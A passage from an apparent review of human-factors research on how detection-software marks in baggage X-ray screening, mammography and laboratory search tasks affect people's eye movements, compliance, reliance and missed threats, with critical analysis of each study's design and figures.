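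| Situation and measure | Exp. 1, verdict only | Exp. 1, with box | Exp. 2, verdict only | Exp. 2, with box |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Box on the defect: defects fixated | 86% | 98% | 74% | 94% |
| Box on an intact bar, defect elsewhere: defects fixated | 86% | 76% | 75% | 54% |
| Box on an intact bar, defect elsewhere: time on the rest of the mould | 1.2 s | 0.7 s | 2.6 s | 1.6 s |
| Box on an intact bar, no defect: time on the rest of the mould | 2.7 s | 1.5 s | 3.9 s | 2.1 s |
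| Defect missed by the software, so no box: defects fixated | 84% | 84% | 69% | 68% |

A misplaced box cut the time participants spent looking at the rest of the mould by about 40 per cent in both experiments, and they looked at the defect less often. Their decisions were no faster, because they spent that time inspecting the box instead of the other bars. Response times alone would therefore not have shown that the box affected the search.

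Errors rose too, by 10 percentage points in the first experiment (from 17 to 27 per cent) and by 25 in the second (from 29 to 54 per cent). The share of defects fixated fell by similar amounts, 10 points in the first experiment and 21 in the second, so most of the extra misses were probably scanning errors. That is plausible for chocolate, because a person who looks straight at a defect will usually recognise it. Looking and detecting are less closely linked when screening bags, so the same drop in fixations could lead to fewer extra misses.

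This study's comparison isn't the one an airport needs, because participants who saw no box had still just read that the mould was faulty, which gave them a good reason to keep looking. A screener whose bag has no mark gets no such prompt. Müller and colleagues acknowledge that this difference accounts for much of the apparent increase in errors. In the second experiment, people with the boxes made about as many errors when the box was in the wrong place (54 per cent) as when the software missed the defect (51 per cent).

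The misses behind those similar error rates seem to differ in kind. When the software missed the defect, participants fixated 68 per cent of the defects but reported only 49 per cent, so in at least 19 of every 100 cases they looked at a defect and did not report it. When the box was misplaced, they fixated 54 per cent and reported 46 per cent, so the minimum was 8 in 100. Some of the fixations may have landed near the defect by chance. Still, a misplaced box seems mostly to have kept people from looking at the defect, whereas after a verdict of "okay" they more often looked at it and failed to report it.

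When a box was misplaced, a few participants barely searched the rest of the mould, a few searched it extensively, and most were somewhere in between. Some participants could therefore have lost almost nothing, although the average loss was one second.

In 2012, Drew, Cunningham and Wolfe published *When and why might a computer-aided detection (CAD) system interfere with visual search?*, which related the effects of marks on performance to eye movements during the search. Müller and colleagues believed that their own later study was the first to do this. In the 2012 study, untrained observers looked for a target hidden in visual noise, a laboratory stand-in for a medical image, and some of them had software that marked most of the targets. In both experiments, observers with the marks examined a smaller share of the image than observers without them. In the first, they also missed more of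 the unmarked targets. In the second, where the marks helped to identify a target rather than to find it, such misses did not increase significantly. Less coverage doesn't always mean more misses, since some of the skipped area may not have needed a direct look.

Marks probably have a stronger effect when the target is hard to find. According to Müller and colleagues, Maltz and Shinar (2003) found this in a search for camouflaged targets in natural terrain. Marks helped more when the search was difficult, but misplaced marks also did more harm. People also followed wrong marks more readily when the marks were generally reliable. Müller and colleagues treat these results as evidence about detection, not eye movements. Their own gaze data show a similar pattern, since a misplaced box lowered the share of defects that people fixated by 10 percentage points in the first experiment and by 21 in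 the second, harder one.

### Radiologists with AI marks

Studies of radiologists have the advantage of testing professionals on realistic images. They have produced opposite results on coverage.

In *Influence of AI Decision Support on Radiologists' Performance and Visual Search* (2025), Gommers, Verboom and colleagues had 12 breast-screening radiologists read mammograms from 150 women, half of whom had cancer. They read them with and without commercial software that scores suspicious regions from 1 to 100. With the software, the radiologists' fixations covered 9.5 per cent of the breast area, compared with 11.1 per cent without it. The researchers counted everything within 2.5° of a fixation as covered. The radiologists also looked at the cancerous region for longer with the software, 5.4 seconds instead of 4.4. Neither their total reading time nor the time their eyes took to reach the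 region changed reliably.

The radiologists also became better at distinguishing cancers from healthy breasts, so Gommers and colleagues describe the narrower search as more efficient. That is fair when the software is mostly right, because the areas outside its marks would usually have contained nothing. But a narrower search could do harm when the software has overlooked a cancer, and the averages don't show whether the radiologists also searched less in those cases.

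*Eye tracking as a tool to quantify the effects of CAD display* (Matsumoto, Kikuchi and colleagues, 2025) found that marks made radiologists look at more of the image. Three radiologists read 180 chest X-rays with boxes around suspected nodules, and read them again without boxes at least two weeks later. With a box on the nodule, their eyes reached it 1.3 seconds sooner and stayed on it 1.3 seconds longer. But they spent 4.9 seconds longer on the whole image, so most of the extra time went to something other than the nodule. Their gaze also covered an extra 10.5 percentage points of the lungs.

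The result shows that marks don't always narrow the search, but it is weak evidence about what they usually do. The main analysis included only images with the box in the right place, so it doesn't cover the cases most relevant to a miscue. The three readers also differed. The one who agreed with the software most often, on 95 per cent of images, was by far the fastest and covered the least of the lungs. That reader also had the lowest coverage without the boxes, so the boxes don't explain the difference.

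The order of the sessions is a bigger problem. All three radiologists read the images with boxes first, so they had already seen every image when they read them without boxes. People tend to search faster with practice, and McCarley's observers nearly halved their time on harmless bags. Familiarity could therefore have shortened the second reading, making it look as if the boxes had lengthened the first.

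*Automation bias in action* (Taib, Partridge and colleagues, 2026) used the opposite order. Ten readers from Britain's breast-screening programme judged 60 cases without software, then judged them again with it six weeks later. For cancers that the software had missed, the readers' median hit rate fell from 71 to 39 per cent, and their fixations fell from 0.47 to 0.44 per second. Familiarity with the cases could explain the drop in fixations. Even if the software caused all of it, the drop amounts to about one fixation in a 30-second reading, which can hardly explain the loss of almost half the hits.

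Taib and colleagues also report slightly shorter fixations (0.54 seconds instead of 0.56) on cases that the software had wrongly marked, but AuntMinnie's *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography*, a news report on the team's later journal paper, gives the same durations for cancers that the software had missed. Either way, the difference is too small to show much about where the readers looked.

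If the eyes moved almost as before while the hit rate fell sharply, the software probably changed how readers interpreted what they saw. *Framing the fallibility of Computer-Aided Detection aids cancer detection*, a 2023 study of people searching mammograms, offers some support for this. In its first experiment, people were more likely to mistake a cancer they had found for a benign mass when the software's mark was wrong. The study also suggests that a mark makes people prioritise one area and search others less.

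### How firmly can the question be answered for baggage?

It is reasonable to infer that marks draw screeners' eyes away from the rest of the bag, but the size of the effect is unknown. Marks narrowed the search in the noise, chocolate and larger mammography studies. The one study where they didn't had three readers and a serious problem with the order of its sessions. The effect should be stronger for screeners because they have only seconds per bag, so time spent on a mark probably leaves less for everything else. Many bombs are also hard for people to recognise, and people seem to depend more on marks when targets are difficult.

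On the other hand, a screener may know that an EDSCB detects only explosives. In the chocolate task, the box was supposed to show why the software had rejected the whole mould, so a participant who found the marked bar intact had some reason to think that the mould was fine. Dismissing an explosives mark gives a screener no such reason to stop looking for knives. Trained screeners might therefore treat checking the mark and searching the rest of the bag as separate tasks. This is plausible, but no published gaze data support it yet. CASRA's recordings may be able to test part of it for APIDS marks.

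The chocolate result for false alarms may matter most for airports, because nearly all the marks that screeners see at a checkpoint are on harmless bags. When a box marked an intact bar and there was no defect anywhere, participants spent only about half as long on the rest of the mould, and they made no more errors. A screener who searched the rest of a marked bag this briefly would almost always be right, and would rarely get feedback suggesting that it was a bad habit. It is not known whether screeners develop that habit. We can't estimate this from the chocolate figures, because they come from students who had just read a verdict on an uncluttered image and expected to find a defect in two out of three images.

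## What happens to a threat when the mark is on something else?

A brief search of a marked bag does harm only when the bag also contains a threat outside the mark, such as a knife in a bag whose marzipan has triggered an explosives alarm. In an experiment with professional screeners, those who sometimes saw such miscues missed more knives, by about 8 percentage points, than those who saw wrong marks only on harmless bags. The experiment recorded decisions and mouse clicks, so it can't show whether screeners failed to look at the knives or looked at them without recognizing them.

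### An experiment that moved only the wrong marks

Huegli and colleagues tested 112 cabin baggage screeners from one international airport. They analysed data from 99, after excluding seven with unusually low detection rates and six who had not completed every image. The 534 test images included 32 with a gun and 32 with a knife. No image contained more than one threat or more than one mark.

The researchers randomly assigned the screeners to three groups, which differed only in where the simulated EDSCB placed its 32 wrong marks. The last two columns of the table can be calculated from the numbers of images.

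| Group | Wrong marks on harmless bags | Wrong marks on bags with a gun | Wrong marks on bags with a knife | Wrongly marked bags with a gun or knife | Unmarked bags with a gun or knife |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| False-alarm group | 32 | 0 | 0 | 0% | 14% |
| Miscue group | 0 | 16 | 16 | 100% | 7% |
| Mixed group | 16 | 8 | 8 | 50% | 11% |

The researchers told everyone the software's hit rate and false-alarm rate. They also warned that a marked bag might have a gun or knife elsewhere in it, but did not say how often this would happen. Screeners got feedback only on 66 practice images. If those images had the same mix as the main test, they gave screeners only about four wrong marks to learn from.

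To reject a bag, screeners had to click on the suspected threat, and a hit counted only if they clicked on the actual threat. This avoids the accidental hits that Kierzkowski and colleagues found with the usual scoring method.

The false-alarm group detected more knives than either of the other groups. A gap of 8 percentage points is two or three of the 32 knives per screener. The false-alarm group also detected more guns than the mixed group, but not reliably more than the miscue group, even though the miscue group had twice as many misplaced marks on bags with guns. Huegli and colleagues had expected misplaced marks to reduce detection less for guns, because guns are larger than knives and vary less in shape.

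Screeners and software together detected 90 to 93 per cent of the bombs, with no reliable difference between groups. Response times did not differ reliably either, whether the bag contained a gun, a knife, a bomb or no threat, so the groups that missed more knives had not simply worked faster.

The false-alarm rate on harmless bags was also similar across the groups, even though one group saw 32 marks on such bags and another saw none. Screeners seem to have dismissed most of the wrong marks. The compliance results support this, since screeners rejected the bag and clicked on the marked object far more often when the mark was right than when it was wrong.

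The miscue group complied with wrong marks less often than the other two groups. Huegli and colleagues conclude that these screeners recognised miscues and adapted to them, which they take as evidence against complacency. They may be right, but a bag with a miscue also contains a real threat to click on. A screener who is unsure about the marzipan but notices a gun will probably click on the gun, which lowers compliance even if the screener is no better at judging marks. The groups did not differ in their stated trust in the software, which was about 3 on a scale from 1 to 7.

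### Which knives did the screeners miss?

The published hit rates appear to cover all 32 knives in each group, and at least half of those knives were in bags with no mark. The rates may therefore not show how often screeners missed knives in bags where the mark was on something else, although CASRA's *Science & Security Issue 34* (2025), in which two of the researchers summarise the experiment, describes the result as misses in those bags.

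If the whole 8-point loss came from bags with miscues, the hit rate for knives in those bags fell by much more than that. In the miscue group, 16 of the 32 knives were in such bags, so their hit rate would have had to fall by about 16 points. In the mixed group, only eight knives were in such bags, so their hit rate would have had to fall by about 32 points.

If every miscue did the same harm, miscues should have made the miscue group miss about twice as many knives as the mixed group, but there was no sign of a difference. Huegli and colleagues suggest that the miscue group learned that a wrong mark always meant there was a threat elsewhere in the bag, and so searched those bags more carefully. The mixed group couldn't learn this because half of its wrong marks were on harmless bags. This explanation is plausible, although screeners had little feedback to learn from. The experiment could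 also have been too small to detect a real difference, with roughly 33 people per group.

Some of the loss may instead have come from unmarked bags, which contained a gun or knife half as often in the miscue group as in the false-alarm group. The miscue group may therefore have searched unmarked bags less carefully, which would partly explain why the false-alarm group did better.

The scoring may have contributed too. If a screener rejected a bag because of the marzipan and never noticed the knife, it counted as a miss. At a checkpoint, that bag would have gone to secondary screening, where a hand search might have found the knife but explosives trace detection would not have. This mistake was impossible in the false-alarm group, because no bag with a knife had a mark.

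Because both groups saw the same bags, the researchers could test whether the misplaced marks led to the misses. Sixteen knives had a miscue in the miscue group but no mark in the false-alarm group, and the other 16 had no mark in either group. If the miscue group detected fewer of the first 16 than the false-alarm group did, but about as many of the other 16, that would tie the misses to the misplaced marks. The paper reports neither comparison, and the individual data are not public because they contain security-sensitive information.

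Even that would not show how the screeners would have done without the software, because every group worked with marks. Studies of other tasks suggest that people miss more unmarked targets when they use marks than when they search unaided. *The message matters*, a 2024 study of software-aided cancer detection, cites earlier experiments in which people missed more cancers outside the marked area than people who searched without marks.

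For bombs, the experiment found only that miscues on some bags did not reduce detection in other bags. In every bag with a bomb, the software marked either the bomb or nothing, so the experiment did not test whether a screener would miss a bomb while a frame was on the marzipan next to it. A real EDSCB could mark the marzipan and miss the bomb.

### Why did students miss so many more?

In a conference paper, Goh, Wiegmann and Madhavan (2005) found that misplaced marks did much more harm. According to Huegli and colleagues, students searched greyscale X-ray images of luggage for knives with the help of software that marked suspect places. Correct marks helped, particularly when the software was generally reliable, but the students missed most of the knives when the mark was elsewhere. This fits the risk of attentional tunnelling that Goh raises in the related dissertation.

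Huegli and colleagues suggest that colour may explain why their effect was smaller. Colour makes prohibited items easier to detect, so a knife might stand out even when a frame draws attention elsewhere. They point out that studies of mammograms, which are also black and white, found larger effects. Colour may well have helped, but neither baggage experiment compared coloured and greyscale versions of the same bags. Metal is also common in luggage, so a blue knife may not stand out much among blue chargers and keys.

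Part of the gap may come from how the two results are expressed. The students' result covers only knives in bags with a misplaced mark, while the 8-point loss is an average that includes many knives in unmarked bags. If the professionals' extra misses were all in bags with a misplaced mark, the comparable loss would be 16 to 32 points. That would be closer to the students' result, though still less dramatic than missing most of the knives.

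The marks also had different meanings. The students' software searched for knives, so dismissing its mark gave them some reason to stop searching, as in the chocolate task. Dismissing an EDSCB mark gives no such reason. The professionals had also received training and an explicit warning about miscues. These differences seem at least as important as colour, but because the two experiments differed in all of these ways, it is unclear how much each contributed.

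### Three ways a mark could hide a knife

The mark could draw the screener's attention first, delaying the search of the rest of the bag. It could lead the screener to stop searching early, once the marked object turns out to be harmless. Or inspecting the marked object could make the screener worse at recognising a different kind of threat afterwards. Huegli and colleagues favour early stopping as a possible explanation, and say that eye tracking could test whether miscues impair scanning, detection or both.

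Each explanation predicts a different gaze record for a bag with a miscue, compared with the same bag without a mark.

| Measure | Attention capture | Early stopping | Impaired recognition |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Coverage outside the mark | Lower only if the screener doesn't add time to make up for the mark | Lower | Unchanged |
| Fixation of the threat | Later, and less often if time is short | Less often | About as often |
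| Dwell time on the threat, once fixated | Unchanged | Unchanged | May be short or long, but the screener fails to identify the threat |
| Search time when the screener finds the threat | Longer | Little changed | Unchanged or slightly longer |
| Search time on a harmless bag with a mark | Longer | Shorter, unless inspecting the mark uses up the time saved | Little changed |

Extra scanning errors would therefore suggest early stopping or capture, and extra recognition errors would suggest impaired recognition.

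**Attention capture.** A red frame is hard to ignore, and a screener has good reason to inspect it first. But starting late on the rest of the bag doesn't by itself explain a miss. Screeners typically needed about 3.4 seconds for a bag with a bomb, well within the 15-second limit, so most should have had time to inspect the marzipan and then find the knife. Capture would cause misses mainly if screeners spend a habitual amount of time on each bag and don't extend it after spending some of it on a mark.

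A conspicuous object can also do harm without attracting the eyes. Shaikh, Mbithi and colleagues (2025), in *Distractor avoidance and early quitting in visual search*, tracked the gaze of 40 people looking for a vertical blue line among tilted ones. On half the displays, one tilted line was large and red and appeared a tenth of a second late. People looked at the red line on 13 per cent of those displays, against 30 per cent for an ordinary comparison line, so they were avoiding the red one.

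They still missed 6.5 per cent of the targets when the red line was present and 4.2 per cent when it wasn't. Misses rose even on displays where they never looked at the line. When the line was present and there was no target, they also scanned about 6 per cent less of the display and answered slightly sooner. Both scanning errors and recognition errors increased, which none of the three explanations predicts in its simple form. Shaikh and colleagues suggest that ignoring the line used up working memory, leaving less for guiding the eyes and identifying objects. But the line was never the target, whereas a screener can't safely ignore a frame that may contain a bomb.

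**Early stopping.** The closest test of whether marks make people stop searching early used letters. *Cue relevance drives early quitting in visual search* (Moher, Delos Reyes and Drew, 2024) analysed data from 163 people, most of them tested online, who searched for a T among Ls in visual noise. One group saw no marks. For the other two groups, every display with a T also had a red circle. The circle was on the T 75 per cent of the time for one group and 25 per cent for the other.

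When the circle was on the wrong letter, people with the reliable circles detected 42 per cent of the Ts, compared with 62 per cent for people with the unreliable circles and 63 per cent for people who saw no circles. On displays without a T, people with the reliable circles stopped searching after 3.3 seconds when a circle appeared, while the group without circles took 4.4 seconds.

Stopping early was fairly sensible for the group with reliable circles. The design meant that when a circle was on an L, there was a T elsewhere on only 20 per cent of displays, compared with 43 per cent in the group with unreliable circles. In the screeners' experiment, the equivalent figures were 100 per cent for the miscue group and 50 per cent for the mixed group. Screeners who had learned those odds should have kept searching, so their extra misses suggest that they hadn't learned them, or that something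 other than a calculated decision to stop was involved.

Researchers also disagree about whether people who stop early need less evidence to decide that there is no target, or need the same amount but accumulate it faster. *Salient distractors influence information accrual rather than quitting threshold in visual search* (Becker, Moher and colleagues, 2025) supports faster accumulation, and reports that the effect reversed when the conspicuous object shared features with the target. Peng, He and colleagues (2025), in *A shared feature between the salient distractor and target*, likewise found that such an object made people give up later, not earlier, when there was no target. A marked block of marzipan looks something like a bomb and nothing like a knife, so it's hard to say whether the mark would make a screener who is looking for both stop earlier or later.

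**Impaired recognition.** People who find one target often miss another in the same image, an error called a subsequent search miss. *From "satisfaction of search" to "subsequent search misses"* (Adamo, Gereke and colleagues, 2021) reviews several explanations. Finding a target may prime people to look for similar ones, or use attention and working memory that they need to find the next. A screener who has just examined a marked item as a possible bomb may be in a similar state, but this is only an analogy, because dismissing a mark is not the same as finding a target.

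The priming account fits an explosives mark particularly well. In simulated baggage searches with nearly 100 possible targets, people missed fewer second targets when the two were alike, and fewest when they were identical. A screener who has just checked an orange block for wires and a detonator may be poorly prepared to notice the thin edge of a blade. The review also reports that after finding one target, people are more likely to miss a second if their eyes reach it 200 to 500 milliseconds after the first. Screeners could therefore miss a knife right next to the marked object.

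Gaze studies support this explanation more strongly in radiology than in simple laboratory displays. In one study of chest X-rays, radiologists had fixated about 90 per cent of the abnormalities they missed. In letter searches, more of the misses were scanning errors. X-ray images of bags resemble the medical images in that objects overlap and a threat can be hard to identify even when a person looks straight at it. But Adamo and colleagues also warn that a depleted working memory may narrow what people take in from peripheral vision, making them less likely to look at the second target. Some scanning errors would therefore also fit this explanation.

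### What can unchanged response times rule out?

Similar response times are evidence mainly against a large attention-capture effect, in which every wrong mark adds several seconds to the search. They don't rule out a smaller delay. Huegli and colleagues used each screener's median time, and only eight of the 32 knives in the mixed group were in bags with a miscue, so even a substantial delay on those eight bags would barely change the median.

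The times on harmless bags are a weak test of early stopping for a similar reason. The miscue group never saw a mark on a harmless bag, and the false-alarm group saw one on only 32 of 406. Even if screeners had cut short their search of marked bags, the median time for all harmless bags would hardly have changed.

People with reliable marks may also hurry on every image. In the experiment by Moher and colleagues, people with reliable circles spent 3.5 seconds on displays that had neither a T nor a circle, compared with 4.4 seconds for the group that never saw circles. All three groups of screeners used software that was equally good at finding bombs, so they could all have picked up the same habit, and detecting it would have required a group without marks.

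Unchanged times on bags with a threat also don't mean that the search was unchanged. In the letter search, many people missed the T when the circle was on the wrong letter, but those who found it took about as long as people without circles. As in the chocolate experiment by Müller and colleagues, a screener could spend longer on the mark and less time on the rest of the bag, and still take the usual time to decide.

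The evidence for early stopping from letter searches is also mixed. Moher and colleagues discuss an experiment by Russell and Kunar in which people took longer when a mark was on a non-target than when there was no mark. Most of those data came from searches in which only 2 per cent of displays had a target.

Impaired recognition is the simplest explanation for the screeners' unchanged response times, because it doesn't require the search to become longer or shorter. This favours it only slightly, since response times would also stay the same if screeners spent more time on the mark and equally less on the rest of the bag. The chocolate experiment makes that shift at least as plausible as impaired recognition.

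The best remedy depends on why screeners miss the threat. CASRA advises telling them to inspect the whole image after an EDSCB alarm, which could prevent scanning errors but would do less to prevent recognition errors. The original paper instead recommends sending every marked bag to secondary screening.

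## How far do screeners rely on marks, and on their absence?

In one experiment, professional screeners dismissed about half of the correct marks on bombs, so sending every marked bag to secondary screening could catch bombs that screeners would otherwise pass. The screeners also passed most of the bombs that the software had left unmarked. They may have trusted the software too little when they dismissed correct marks and too much when they passed unmarked bombs, or they may not have recognised the bombs, which would explain both errors. These explanations are hard to separate because almost all the evidence comes from verdicts and questionnaires, not gaze.

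### Why rare bombs pull compliance and reliance apart

Compliance means treating a bag as a threat because the software marked it, and reliance means treating a bag as safe because the software did not. A screener who dismisses most marks but passes almost every unmarked bag shows low compliance and high reliance. The rarity of bombs encourages this pattern.

Suppose that 10 of every 10,000 bags contain explosives, which is still far more than at a real checkpoint. Suppose also that the software detects 75 per cent of the explosives and wrongly marks 7 per cent of the other bags, the same rates as in the miscue experiment by Huegli and colleagues.

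| | Bags with explosives | Bags without explosives | Chance that the bag contains explosives |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Marked | 7.5 | 699.3 | 1 in 94 |
| Unmarked | 2.5 | 9,290.7 | 1 in 3,717 |
| All bags | 10 | 9,990 | 1 in 1,000 |

A marked bag is about ten times as likely as an average bag to contain explosives, and an unmarked bag is about a quarter as likely. But the screener sees 93 wrong marks for every correct one, and more than 3,700 safe unmarked bags for every unmarked bag with explosives.

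*Benefits of Decision Support Systems in Relation to Task Difficulty* (Huegli, Merks and Schwaninger, 2022) describes two errors that experience with the software could produce. After many false alarms, people may start to ignore its marks, which psychologists call the cry-wolf effect. Because the software rarely misses a threat, people may also stop checking unmarked bags properly and overlook the few threats it does miss. Psychologists call these oversights omission errors.

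Both habits would make a screener right nearly all the time. But being right as often as possible is a poor goal, because missing a bomb is far worse than searching a harmless bag. On these numbers, rejecting every marked bag would lead to about 93 needless searches for each bomb found, compared with about 3,700 for rejecting every unmarked bag. A screener therefore has good reason to treat marked bags much more cautiously than unmarked ones, even though nearly all bags in both groups are safe.

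### What screeners did when the software was right and when it missed

Huegli, Merks and Schwaninger tested 100 professional screeners and analysed data from 98. Each screener judged 384 images, of which 16 contained a bomb, 16 a gun and 16 a knife, all inside electronic devices. One group saw the devices in separate trays and had no software. A second group saw the same trays with a simulated EDSCB. A third group also had the EDSCB but saw the devices inside bags, where they are harder to inspect. The software marked 12 of the 16 bombs and wrongly marked 34 harmless images. It never marked an image with a gun or knife, so there were no miscues.

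| Screeners' verdicts with the EDSCB | Devices in trays | Devices in bags |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Correct marks dismissed | 42% | 54% |
| Wrong marks dismissed | 87% | 92% |
| Unmarked bombs passed | 60% | 82% |
| Unmarked harmless images passed | 91% | 97% |

These percentages imply that screeners and software together detected about 53 per cent of the bombs in trays and 39 per cent of those in bags, although the software alone marked 75 per cent. At least for bombs, screeners would have done better by rejecting every marked image and passing the rest.

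Screeners in the tray group avoided few needless searches compared with a policy of rejecting every marked image and no others. That policy would have rejected 34 harmless images, and by calculation the screeners rejected about 32. The group that saw bags rejected only about 12. The comparison is slightly unfair to the screeners because they also had to find guns and knives, all of which the policy would have missed. Some of their false alarms were probably on objects that looked like weapons.

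The screeners dismissed about nine in ten wrong marks and about half of the correct ones, so they could partly tell the two apart. Huegli, Merks and Schwaninger describe this as a moderate cry-wolf effect, and suggest that screeners complied less when the devices were in bags because correct marks were harder to recognise there.

It is unclear whether the two groups differed in how well they recognized threats, because the answer depends on which measure of sensitivity fits these screeners better. For marked images, d′ calculated from the group averages was about 1.3 in both groups, which suggests that those who saw bags were just less willing to call "threat". But d_a, which allows for the greater spread of evidence from threats, was about 1.0 for trays and 0.8 for bags.

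The experiment also can't show that false alarms caused the dismissals, because both groups saw the same number of false alarms. Huegli, Merks and Schwaninger (2020) provide better evidence for that. They tested 122 screeners with simulated EDSCB of varying quality and found that screeners complied less when a smaller share of the marks was correct. In the experiment with electronic devices, 12 of 46 marks were correct. The share is far smaller at a checkpoint, so screeners there might dismiss even more of the correct marks.

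In the same 2020 experiment, the EDSCB brought only small benefits when screeners were already good at detecting the threats unaided and confident about it. When unaided performance was lower, software with a high d′ brought large benefits. Screeners also complied less on difficult targets than on easy ones, so they seem most likely to dismiss marks on the bombs they most need help detecting.

### Did the software make screeners worse, or just fail to help?

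Huegli, Merks and Schwaninger argue that screeners missed unmarked bombs because they relied too much on the software. But a screener who ignored the software could also miss these bombs by failing to recognise them. To show that the missing marks made screeners miss more bombs, we need to know how often screeners miss the same bombs without the software.

The paper does not give that figure, but its results allow a rough estimate for the trays. Screeners without software detected fewer of the 16 bombs than those with it, so they must have missed more than about 47 per cent. If the four unmarked bombs were about as difficult as the other 12, over-reliance accounts for at most about 13 of the 60 percentage points, and screeners would have missed most of those bombs without the software too. But with only four unmarked bombs, one unusually easy or difficult image could change this estimate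 a lot. For the devices in bags there was no group without software, so we can't estimate how much of the 82 per cent is due to over-reliance.

The marks had some influence. Screeners detected 58 per cent of marked bombs and 40 per cent of unmarked ones in trays, and 46 per cent and 18 per cent in bags. If we again assume that the marked and unmarked bombs were equally difficult to detect, marks made a difference of 18 percentage points for trays and 28 for bags. But some or all of that difference could come from marks helping screeners find the marked bombs, rather than from the absence of marks making them miss the unmarked ones.

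The experiment does include a comparison with unaided screeners for guns and knives, and the result is reassuring. Screeners with the EDSCB detected these weapons about as well as screeners without it, even though it marked none of them. They don't seem to have taken the absence of an explosives mark to mean that the whole image was safe. This result applies only to images without any mark, so it doesn't conflict with the later miscue experiment, in which screeners missed knives.

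The British breast-screening study and the letter search by Moher and colleagues suggest that software can make people perform worse than they would unaided, at least in tasks other than baggage screening. Screeners could likewise miss more unmarked bombs than they would without the software, but nobody seems to have measured this directly.

A better way to measure compliance and reliance is to compare each person's verdicts with their own unaided baseline. In *Effects of Trust, Self-Confidence, and Feedback on the Use of Decision Automation*, a study of a different task, participants first worked without the system. The researchers then calculated separately how far each person's response criterion moved when the system showed a red cue and when it showed a green one. Someone who ignores the system would score about zero on both measures, but the usual percentages could make the same person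 appear to rely on the software for 60 per cent of unmarked bombs.

### Does it help to show where the threat is?

Aids that mark a target's suspected location generally help people more than aids that only indicate whether a target is present. In *Automation in visual inspection tasks*, Chavaillaz, Schwaninger and colleagues (2018) had 140 people search X-ray images of cabin baggage. Twenty had no software. The others had direct cues that pointed out the suspected threat, indirect cues that indicated only that there was one, or a choice of direct, indirect or no cues. The software was more reliable for some participants than for others.

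Detection and response time were clearly better with direct cues, and more reliable software improved performance and increased trust. Letting participants choose their type of support brought no benefit. They could have changed it as they went along, but they just selected the one they preferred. That gives airports little reason to let screeners turn marks on and off, although an experiment with longer use might give a different result.

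Wiegmann, McCarley and colleagues (2006), in *Age and automation interact to influence performance*, also compared two aids. According to Liechty (2019), in *The Effect of Differing Degrees of Automation and Reliability*, one aid highlighted the suspect area and the other displayed a text message recommending that the participant stop or pass the bag. Participants with either aid distinguished bags with threats from harmless ones better than participants without an aid, and the highlighting helped more. However, the text appeared only after the image had disappeared, so participants could not check the advice against the bag. This difference in timing may explain some of the highlighting's advantage over the text.

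A mark on a suspect object also both implies that there is a threat and shows where it might be. Liechty separated these two kinds of information by testing two aids. One drew a yellow circle on every image, around the area most likely to contain a knife, whether or not there was one. The other drew a frame around the whole image, red for "stop" or green for "pass". The image stayed visible with the aid for between a quarter of a second and three seconds.

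In one experiment, 30 people used aids that were 90 per cent reliable. In another, 30 different people used aids that were 60 per cent reliable. Everyone also searched without an aid, and they all knew in advance how reliable the aids were. Half of the images contained a knife.

Both of the 90 per cent reliable aids raised d′. Liechty writes in the dissertation's abstract that the circle helped more, but a direct comparison found no reliable difference between the aids. Liechty also used the results at different viewing times to estimate d′ with unlimited time, which came to 2.39 without an aid, 2.62 with the coloured frame and 2.98 with the circle. Only the improvement with the circle was large enough to be convincing. Participants did not accumulate information any faster with the aids, so the circle seems to have improved what they could eventually recognise.

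Participants did neither better nor worse with the 60 per cent reliable aids than without aids, which suggests that they sensibly ignored advice that was little better than chance. The result may be too optimistic for airports, because Liechty told participants how poor the aids were. Her averages also combine images where the aid was right with those where it was wrong, so a gain on some images could have hidden a loss on others.

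### How far do people fall short of the best use?

Doing better with the software than without it is a low standard, because someone who is worse than the software can meet it by copying the software some of the time. A stricter test is whether people do as well as they could by combining their own judgement with the software's.

Boskemper, Bartlett and McCarley (2021), in *Measuring the Efficiency of Automation-Aided Performance in a Simulated Baggage Screening Task*, applied this test. Participants searched coloured X-ray images for a knife, with and without text advice that was right 93 per cent of the time. The researchers compared participants' performance with the predictions of several statistical models, ranging from ideal to very inefficient use of the aid. Performance came closest to the least efficient of these, which assumes that people defer to the aid half the time, whatever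 the image shows.

An invented example shows how costly this is. Suppose that half of the bags contain a threat, a person working alone is right 80 per cent of the time, and the aid is right 93 per cent of the time. Deferring at random on half of the bags gives:

0.5 × 93% + 0.5 × 80% = 86.5%

With the aid, the person does better than before but worse than the aid alone. If the two make errors independently, the best possible combination of their judgements is right about 94 per cent of the time. To achieve that, the person would have to overrule the aid only when the image left very little doubt. Most of the available gain comes from deferring to the aid more often, and only about one percentage point from correcting it.

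Across three experiments, Boskemper and colleagues varied the timing of the aid's advice, how certain participants were about what the target would look like, and the prevalence of threats. Performance was similar in all three experiments and much further from ideal than in earlier studies with abstract signals. Visual search itself may make it harder to use an aid well, perhaps because people who have just searched a bag and found nothing are reluctant to believe that they missed a knife.

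Liechty's results for the coloured frame fit this pattern. The frame alone had a d′ of 2.56, and participants without an aid had an estimated d′ of 2.39. Ideal use of the frame would have produced about 3.2, again assuming independent errors, but participants with the frame reached only 2.62, barely better than the frame alone.

Age also affects how people use an aid. In *Effects of Age on Utilization and Perceived Reliability* (McCarley, Wiegmann and colleagues, 2003), 45 young and 45 elderly adults screened simulated luggage, some with an aid that had a 90 per cent hit rate and a 25 per cent false-alarm rate. The aid improved sensitivity only for the younger participants. The researchers suggest that the older participants used its advice too little, even though both groups judged it equally reliable. Whether the advice came before or after the image made little difference. Most screeners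 are much younger than the elderly group, so the finding may matter less at airports.

Zhou found a more favourable result. With simple "Danger" and "Safe" messages alongside the red rectangles, the students' d′ was higher than the software's by about 70 per cent when the software was 70 per cent reliable, by 41 per cent when it was 80 per cent reliable and by 11 per cent when it was 90 per cent reliable. But when the 90 per cent reliable software also gave less certain messages, "Warning" and "Possible safe", the students' d′ fell to 1.87, well below the software's 2.56. The more detailed advice seems to have given the students more opportunities to overrule software that was usually right.

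We can't tell from these results whether people normally outperform their software. Each reliability group had only six students, and Zhou excluded one participant for being less accurate than the software. Excluding him might be a reasonable way to check that participants understood the task, but it also removes the kind of poor use that Boskemper and colleagues found. Zhou did not test the students without software, so we don't know how much they gained from it or how close they came to ideal use.

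### When a false alarm looks like a threat

People comply with more marks when the software's mistakes are understandable. In *Some cues are more equal than others*, Chavaillaz, Schwaninger and colleagues (2020) asked 120 students to find guns and knives in greyscale images of baggage. Half of the students saw wrong marks on objects that resembled a weapon, while the rest saw them on objects that clearly did not, such as a plastic box.

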